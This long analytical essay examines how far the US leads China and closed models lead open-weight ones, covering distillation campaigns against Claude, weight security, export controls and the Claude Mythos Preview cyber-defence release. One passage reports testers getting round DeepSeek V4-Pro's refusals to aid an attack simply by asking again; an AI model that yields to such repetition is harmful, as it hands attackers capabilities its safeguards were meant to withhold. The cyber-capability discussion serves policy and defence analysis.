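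### The lead of closed over open-weight models

Epoch put open-weight models three months behind closed ones in October 2025, and four months behind on average between January and May 2026. It notes that this gap closely resembles the one between the United States and China, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. For now, anyone can usually download a Chinese model that catches up. The two gaps would diverge if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights or an American company published its best ones.

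It is odd, then, that Epoch puts the gap at seven months in one case and four in the other. The periods differ, but the method probably explains some of the discrepancy too. Epoch also gives the four-month gap as 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate, and compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. As with GLM-5.1, the four-month figure may be shorter because it counts from when the frontier advanced.

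The most detailed separate measurement concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with closed ones released earlier. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute estimates the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

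Other groups find similar gaps on cyber tasks. Lyptus Research puts open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026 Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch and the British institute use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, but was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

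AISI describes the gap as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. Once it ends, attackers get the same abilities at lower cost and with hardly any safeguards. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused to help with an attack, but the testers got round this by asking again. Defenders also can't assume that the next gap will be as long. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute has recorded, and it says it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat them.

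### Why the figures may be wrong

All these comparisons use public release dates. American companies often keep their strongest models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the American lead is probably longer than measured. ChinaTalk's analysis adds two months to account for this, raising the lead from six or seven months to eight or nine, but the adjustment is a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check. Comparisons among American companies could be off in either direction, because outsiders don't know which company is holding back more.

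Developers can also train a model to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trail by almost twice as much on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones. If the same correction applied to Epoch's four-month gap, the gap would be nearly eight months. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and some of those companies may run the models badly. The British institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

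The gap also varies by field. Epoch found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, and ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding. The coding gap matters far more to a careful leader than the furniture gap, because most AI research is software work. An average over many tests could therefore overstate the lead in coding, the ability that would speed up a race most.

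### Measured leads and Greenblatt's plans

The measured leads are long enough only for Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company uses its own lead for safety.

| Lead | Approximate length | Plan C: 2 to 9 months | Plan B: 1 to 3 years | Plan A: about 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American company over the next | 2 to 3 months | Barely | No | No |
| United States over China | 6 to 7 months, or 8 to 9 counting unreleased models | Yes | No | No |
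| Closed over open-weight models | 4 months overall, 4 to 7 on cyber tasks | Yes | No | No |

Plans A and B rely on governments, not on today's lead, to provide the time. Under Plan C, the time available depends on who the nearest careless developer is. If the runner-up in California is careless, the leader has two or three months. If every leading American company is careful, it has six months or more. A law that made all the American companies equally careful could therefore more than double the time available. Even then, the lead would be shorter than the year or more that Kokotajlo thinks the work will take.

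### How large a lead would be enough

Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States should first get further ahead, through stricter export controls and measures against copying, and would then feel more comfortable about slowing down. When she asked in 2026 how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies they favoured, she thinks they simply believed that a bigger lead was better.

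If no lead is ever considered long enough to use, the careful leader's strategy fails, however good the chips and the engineers are. Sacks treated his estimated lead of six to nine months this way when he said that "every month counts". There is some case for wanting a longer lead, but on Greenblatt's estimates, using a lead of a few months matters more than lengthening it. Someone who accepts those estimates has a reason to use the present lead for safety even while trying to lengthen it.

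Qian thinks the difficulty is more psychological than technical. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as about to win. She believes many are still reacting to the shock of January 2025. They suspect that China has a hidden advantage that the tests don't capture. She reviews six commonly cited advantages, including talent, electricity, data and the wide use of Chinese open-weight models, and argues that people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

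Electricity is the clearest case. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power doesn't help a company that lacks chips. Qian accepts that cheap electricity makes it easier to run inefficient chips. Her point that China has less electricity per person is a weaker argument, because a data centre depends on local supply, not on the country's population.

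Qian disputes the claim that China's surveillance and control of its own internet give it more training data, arguing that Chinese and American companies pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Pretraining also matters less than it used to. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it took up 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and projects that this will fall to 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, the share for post-training, which teaches a finished base model particular skills, is projected to rise from about 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is far less developed than America's.

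The evidence on talent is more mixed. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. She adds that leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. The study shows that researchers who had already moved to America mostly stayed, but not where new graduates go. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more and more of them now stay there to work. Qian's better argument is that even if researchers were leaving America, too few would probably go during a slowdown to change who is ahead.

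## How rivals catch up

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. That gap is small given the difference in resources. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

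A follower can keep up on a smaller budget because the leader has already done some of the work. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, read its papers, hire its staff or steal its weights. Each of these can shorten the time a careful leader has for safety work.

### What copying is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that American companies would be about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones without distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based this estimate on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP estimates that distillation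 cuts the lead by about 6.5 months.

A compute advantage can be expressed as a lead in time because chips become more plentiful and algorithms improve every year. A company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs 16-fold growth, or four doublings, to reach the leader's present level. IFP's figure of 13 months therefore implies a doubling every 3.25 months, or about 13-fold growth a year. The same advantage would equal a lead of 16 months if annual growth were eightfold, and about ten months if it were 30-fold.

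Nobody knows well how quickly the compute needed for a given test score falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 16-fold fall each year using one way of averaging the data and a 60-fold fall using another. At those rates, a follower could make up a factor of 16 in compute in eight to twelve months without buying any new chips. At the older rate that Carlsmith uses, a halving every eight months, it would take 32 months.

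The historical trend may also include some of the copying that IFP wants to subtract from it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better training data, with new algorithms contributing less than people assumed. Companies can make some of that data with stronger models, a practice called distillation. Subtracting the effect of distillation from a trend that already includes it would count it twice.

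The evidence on distillation is limited. IFP relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek did with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment of this kind, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek owned both models, so it had full access to the powerful model's reasoning, and the small model started far behind. A company whose model is already nearly as good as its rival's might gain much less.

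Subtracting the 6.5 months won back from a 13-month lead leaves 6.5 months, almost exactly the measured lead. This match checks only the difference between the two numbers, since a 20-month lead with 13.5 months won back would fit just as well. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, and it adds two months to the measured lead for models that American companies haven't released. With both adjustments, the lead without drafting comes to more than 15 months, though ChinaTalk's headline figure is 13 to 14.

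Another weakness is that the ratio of 16 compares two groups of companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cautiously assumes that China pools almost all its compute while the United States pools hardly any. If four American companies split their side's compute equally, each would have only four times as much as a single Chinese project. At IFP's rate, that is a lead of 6.5 months, before accounting for any copying.

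*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an August report from IFP (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), puts the compute advantage at tenfold. Khan gave the Hindustan Times a separate estimate in October.

| Estimate | Advantage in compute | Lead now | Lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's calculation, described by ChinaTalk | 16-fold | About 6.5 months | About 13 months |
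| Fist and colleagues | 10-fold | About 8 months | About 15 months |
| Khan, in the Hindustan Times | No figure | 3 to 6 months | Almost double |

These estimates come largely from the same people, so they aren't independent, and they don't fit together perfectly. At 3.25 months for each doubling, a tenfold advantage is worth less than 11 months, so compute alone can't account for Fist and colleagues' 15 months. Their figure for distillation, about seven months, comes from what they call a US industry estimate. American AI companies want the government to act against distillation, which gives them a reason to prefer a high figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the value of a tenfold compute advantage at one to two years. The estimates agree that copying has a large effect, but they don't justify planning around a figure as exact as 6.5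 months.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* gives a different argument that copying has a large effect. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, and the institute thinks a regular cycle of copying explains this better than independent innovation. But a constant ratio of Chinese to American compute would also produce a constant lag, even without copying.

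### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The technique is useful to rivals because American companies now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit without spending compute on the failed attempts.

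In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI and Google also reported campaigns against their own models. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, testified to the US Senate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all considered this a breach of their terms of service, and therefore of contract.

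The numbers reported in September were much larger. Anthropic's threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives totals for four of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
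|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

These total about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. The companies' totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company relied on Claude most. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have reached about 80 million in three months. Between the two reports, Anthropic may also have become better at detecting campaigns, which would exaggerate the growth.

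Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. WDEZ, an American radio station, reports the allegation that both companies then trained on Claude's answers. Two days before the report came out, the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including all four in the table. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the agencies said these companies had been systematically mining American models since 2024.

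Chinese companies have said little in public about particular distillation campaigns. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to the blogger ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that only 37 days had passed between the two releases, too few to train such a model. This is a reasonable defence against the White House's claim, which was published without proof, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's claim that Moonshot was using other Claude models from May. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, did not immediately reply to a later accusation about its GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny owing their progress to distillation.

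The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a company learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* concludes that the February campaigns probably had very mixed effects. Much distillation consists of using a good model to clean up and improve existing data, and several companies' models can do that. The Hindustan Times points out that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. That is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the internet is full of text written by American models, and anyone who trains on internet data will pick some up.

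#### What the new defences achieve

In October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99% less reasoning data. This data is the working-out that Claude writes before it answers, and it is especially valuable for training. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI tested its own protections by having people try to recover its models' hidden reasoning, and ChinaTalk reports that their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%.

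Anthropic's defences against distillation also burden some legitimate customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* says Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests since 24 September. By its own count, Anthropic wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, and some developers have had to rewrite their software. Anthropic also turned away traffic from accounts it suspected, which the Hindustan Times says might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. A company in a close race may not want to give up that much if its American rivals don't do the same. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud providers to take part.

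The 90 to 99% figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will last. Even a large reduction could have a fairly small effect, since 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is still about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Matching a frontier model takes far more data than that, though. Hiding the reasoning also protects less in agentic coding, because customers receive the code and can run it to check whether it works. ChinaTalk thinks China has drafted most in this field, which could also speed up AI research.

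The defences would have to stop almost every company to be fully effective. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can freely distil it from that developer's model. Uren (2026) was pessimistic on similar grounds in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, published three months before Anthropic's announcement.

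Governments can make unauthorised distillation riskier. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw it at industrial scale and punish it as severely as breaches of the chip export rules. Just Security, an online law journal, published a case for government action on the ground that Chinese military and intelligence services could use the extracted capabilities. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House accused China of such campaigns in an April memo and planned to share information about them with American companies. Such rules would be hard to enforce against a company with no business in the United States. They would also have to leave room for companies that distil with permission, a balance that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls particularly challenging.

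Some Chinese executives have their own reasons to stop distilling other companies' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from doing so. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two explanations from the press, that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House and that he thinks distillation can close the gap with Claude but makes it hard to surpass. If that view of distillation is right, cutting off Chinese companies from it would lengthen the American lead now and give them more reason to develop methods that could end it later.

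### Theft of weights

A company that steals the leader's weights still needs chips to run the model, and it doesn't automatically learn how to build the next one. But if the stolen model can do AI research, it can help the company learn how.

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for protecting model weights. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professionals who attack whatever target is easiest. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and dishonest employees. Level 4 is meant to stop routine hacking by the most capable states, and level 5 is meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. A model that determined which country led in AI would be a top-priority target, so the leader would need level 5 to count on keeping its lead.

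American companies do not yet appear able to protect their model weights from states. In August, Fist and colleagues recommended that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and government researchers agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that no proven standard for resisting states existed. Anthropic's delay in November was also partly meant to improve its security.

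Policy could do a lot to prevent the theft of model weights, because their owner controls where they are kept. Researchers who can reach a model only from a few guarded rooms get less done, so a developer that accepts this alone loses some ground to one that doesn't. If the government paid for secure facilities or required the same protection of everyone, the careful developer wouldn't bear the whole burden. Security has to be in place before the dangerous model exists, because improving it after a theft can't restore the lead.

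### Algorithms and data

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes two ways, besides distillation, that a company with little compute might catch up. It might innovate faster than rivals with more compute, or it might copy their innovations. Algorithms are harder to protect than weights, because a person can remember an algorithm.

Copying can be quick even when the inventor publishes few details. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one, o1. They benefited partly from knowing that it could be done, since competitors who see that a method works can stop exploring alternatives and put their resources into it.

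Releasing a product gives this away, so only a ban on releases could keep it secret. Companies can still publish fewer details, and many do, but safety methods often reach other developers in the same papers as other technical details. A careful leader that stopped publishing altogether would make it harder for rivals to adopt its precautions, and the third condition for its strategy partly depends on rivals adopting them.

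The idea that scarcity makes companies more inventive has some support. DeepSeek developed a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate different parts of a text. The blogger mtslive notes in *America First* that several Chinese techniques have become central to American models. ChinaTalk isn't persuaded that this gives China an advantage, citing Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find improvements faster, since companies with more can run more experiments. Chinese innovations also reach American companies, which can use them on many more chips.

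A company may need a lot of compute to benefit from an innovation. Epoch's study of software progress suggests that much of the measured improvement could come from a handful of changes that help most at large scale. A company with less compute might read about such a change and gain little from it. Epoch doubts that copied ideas make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

Data may spread more easily than algorithms. Leading companies pay high prices for new training datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell these more widely a few months later, at much lower prices. In its hypothetical example of two identical companies, the one that waits gets the same training for a tenth of the price and can spend the savings elsewhere. Qian confirms that Chinese companies buy such specialised data.

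The leader could pay suppliers of datasets and environments for exclusive use, or the government could restrict sales to Chinese companies. Exclusive contracts would raise the leader's costs, because suppliers would charge more to make up for losing their other customers. Export rules would be hard to apply to datasets, which are easy to copy and resell, and would not stop other American companies from buying the same environments.

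### Researchers

A researcher who changes jobs may know which experiments failed as well as which worked, and labs rarely publish their failures. Two researchers who returned to China are Yang Zhilin, now chief executive of Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist.

Qian cites them as the exceptions that people generalise from, since 87 of the 100 researchers in the study she relies on stayed in America. That supports her claim that America isn't losing its talent, but it is less useful for judging how much knowledge leaks, because one researcher who leaves can explain what they know to a new employer no matter how many others stay. The study also covers institutions of all kinds, and only researchers who worked on the most advanced models would know the methods that matter most.

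However, knowledge is of limited use without the staff and compute to apply it. Qian reports that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Researchers at Chinese companies have less freedom to try new ideas because compute is scarce. That makes it harder to recruit people from America, where pay is also much higher.

Keeping Chinese researchers out of American companies would probably shorten the lead. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. A rule that drove them away would send their knowledge to China much faster than the small number of researchers now returning does, and American companies would lose their work. Companies can instead share sensitive findings with fewer employees, though this slows their work somewhat because colleagues can't build on results they haven't heard about.

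### Chips

Governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas, because chips are physical and only a few companies can make the best ones. Fist and colleagues say that controls on chipmaking machines have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI compute. But the advantage in compute that companies can use is only about tenfold, because Chinese companies also use chips made abroad. The US government has approved the sale of some powerful ones, including Nvidia's H200, and smugglers bring in others. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung may be making chips for firms that secretly act for Chinese customers. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China.

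Rented chips seem to matter for China's best models. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire reports this as a claim about banned chips, while Fist and colleagues say Chinese companies could legally use such chips through cloud services. American rules stopped companies from shipping the chips to China but let Chinese customers use them elsewhere. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting, and Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If so, their owners are bearing much of the cost of the tighter rules.

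Even strict export controls may not stop a rival from training one dangerous model, which is a serious limitation for a careful leader that fears this outcome. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have slowed China substantially but constrain a whole industry better than a single training run. A company that is short of chips can still gather enough for one large project by giving up something else, such as experiments or customers.

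Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a House committee that export controls and limited capital together hold back Chinese companies, especially start-ups. So if the gap widened, tighter export rules would not be the only cause.

Fist and colleagues want Congress to close the gaps with three bills. The MATCH Act would restrict more chipmaking machines, the AI OVERWATCH Act would make the ban on exporting the most advanced chips law, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location so that smuggling is easier to detect. They think tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100-fold and lengthen the lead by several months. If Chinese companies also stopped distilling, the lead could in the best case exceed two years. Anthropic expects that acting on both chips and distillation would give a lead of 12 to 24 months. That could be long enough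 for the safety work, which Kokotajlo estimates will probably take more than a year, if the American companies used the time together.

Export controls cost American chipmakers sales and give China a reason to replace their products. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. The AI Futures Project doubted that China could make enough compute to matter by 2027, partly because Huawei depended on advanced wafers from Taiwan. Replacing American chips slowly doesn't help a follower in the next year or two, but it limits how long the controls can maintain the gap. On lost sales, Fist and colleagues reply that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China is one that an American organisation can't use.

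Rostoum argues in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* that the United States can't win by restricting China alone and has to build faster than China by investing in talent, compute and infrastructure. That might lengthen the US lead, but it does little for safety unless somebody later uses the extra months for safety work.

### Leaks between American companies

Hardly any of these measures protect an American company from its American rivals. Google and OpenAI can buy the same chips as Anthropic, and none of the three has the sixteenfold compute advantage over the others that supports IFP's estimate. Their researchers live in the same few cities, go to the same parties and can move to a competitor without leaving the country. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid such moves.

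The evidence on how much job changes help rivals catch up is mostly anecdotal. Epoch lists gossip and job changes among the ways that ideas spread, and the quick response to o1 suggests that they spread quickly, but nobody seems to have measured how many months it takes. It would also be hard to distinguish the spread of ideas from independent discovery, because companies with similar staff, data and equipment are likely to try similar things at about the same time.

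Distillation is the exception, as American companies have so far treated it mainly as a foreign problem. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report from early April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese distillation attempts. The three companies give up little by cooperating, since it protects them all from outsiders and leaves them free to compete with one another.

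The government could slow domestic leaks by requiring more secrecy or enforcing noncompete agreements. Either would make it harder for researchers to leave a company whose safety practices worry them, and for careful developers to share their methods. It would also strengthen whichever company was ahead, careful or not. Without such rules, if the United States completely stopped smuggling, theft and foreign distillation, it could lead China by two years while its leading company remained two or three months ahead of the next American one.

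## Claude Mythos Preview: a limited release to gain time for defence

A leading developer can also use its lead without slowing down, by keeping its current model from the public while it works on the next one. This gives others time to prepare before rivals release something similar. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers.

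Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding and reasoning, though Anthropic hadn't built the model for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

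The last example is closest to what worried Anthropic. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working exploits and link those exploits into a complete attack. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic didn't release it to everyone.

On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days. It planned to release models of this class to the public once it had safeguards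 that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic gave up sales and computing power for the project, but it didn't have to pause research. It therefore gave up much less than it would have by pausing and using up its lead. Whether the project would work depended on how soon somebody else released an equally capable model and how quickly the partners could repair their software.

### How long the lead lasted

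AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network gives the best dates. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The table also uses results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from AISI's joint test with its American counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

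| Model | Date | Complete attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released in February 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Announced on 7 April | 3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Released in late April | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Tested by May | 6 |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Released in June | 0 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Weights due by 27 July | 1 |

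OpenAI matched the first version of Mythos Preview on this test in a little over two weeks. It also sold GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards that are absent when the institutes test American models. A month later, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models as capable as Mythos Preview. If that was right, OpenAI was already taking a risk that Anthropic had refused to take. But GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at the kinds of attack that worried Anthropic most, and a test on a single simulated network can't show whether it was.

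Open-weight models took longer. AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month gap on cyber tasks would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. Kimi K3's one success came slightly earlier, but it doesn't show that Moonshot had caught up. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, just past Claude Opus 4.6's 16 and well short of the first Mythos Preview's 22. It also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome, while the most cyber-capable models succeeded in 20 on average.

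Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Zhipu said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, it produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On that measure, Mythos's lead over open-weight models lasted a little under five months.

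Other results suggest a longer lead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Zhipu's own figures comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much worse at exploiting hardened software (54.4% to 78.0%). Open-weight models caught up first at finding flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do, and later at exploiting them.

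Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training doesn't seem to delay this for long. In November, Colville reported in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data and still produced a model only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key benchmark.

### What defenders did with five months

Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. It fixed 271 in a later release with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's account in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic published its first progress report on 22 May. By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put out a release with over five times as many patches as usual.

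Open-source projects patched flaws much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of them, and Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human experts had checked 1,752 and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 to the software's maintainers, and 75 of those had patches. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Companies that repaired their own code with another Claude model patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

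The backlog remained in September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviews Anthropic's public ledger. Of 26,153 findings of all severities, Anthropic had reported about 2,500 to maintainers. At that pace, reporting the rest would take about four more years. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in the subject, but its figures come from Anthropic's records.

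The four-year figure probably overstates the danger, because many of the findings are less serious than Claude estimated. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while maintainers called only 51.3% serious. A few of the findings had also been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, was more sceptical of the whole project. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls it a fantastic publicity move, complains that Anthropic won't release the details, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Zhipu's figures for finding flaws had GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model within a point and a half of each other by August, which fits his view fairly well. The AISI results are better evidence for a lead in carrying out attacks, and AISI had no reason to flatter Anthropic.

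### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach over time, so a government that wants to keep a particular hacking ability from criminals has to control more and more people. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect.

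She proposes using the delay to prepare for when everyone has the ability. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, or by predicting a dangerous ability before any model has it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as more companies become able to build advanced models.

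The third condition for a careful leader's success concerns what rivals can do when the lead ends, and a buffer makes it measurable. For Mythos Preview, the condition is that by the time an equally capable model is free to download, the organisations that matter have fixed the flaws it could exploit. They need time to find, check and report each flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. Mozilla and the large partners could probably do most of this within five months, but the volunteer projects couldn't, and some old equipment never gets updates.

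The months after Zhipu published GLM-5.3 were a first test of the limited release. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little harm. But defenders had been patching since April, so little harm in September is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done. It could equally mean that the extra time for patching worked or that people had exaggerated the danger.

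In October, developers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He notes that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. He also thinks a rush of disclosures and overworked emergency teams could be signs of a successful repair effort.

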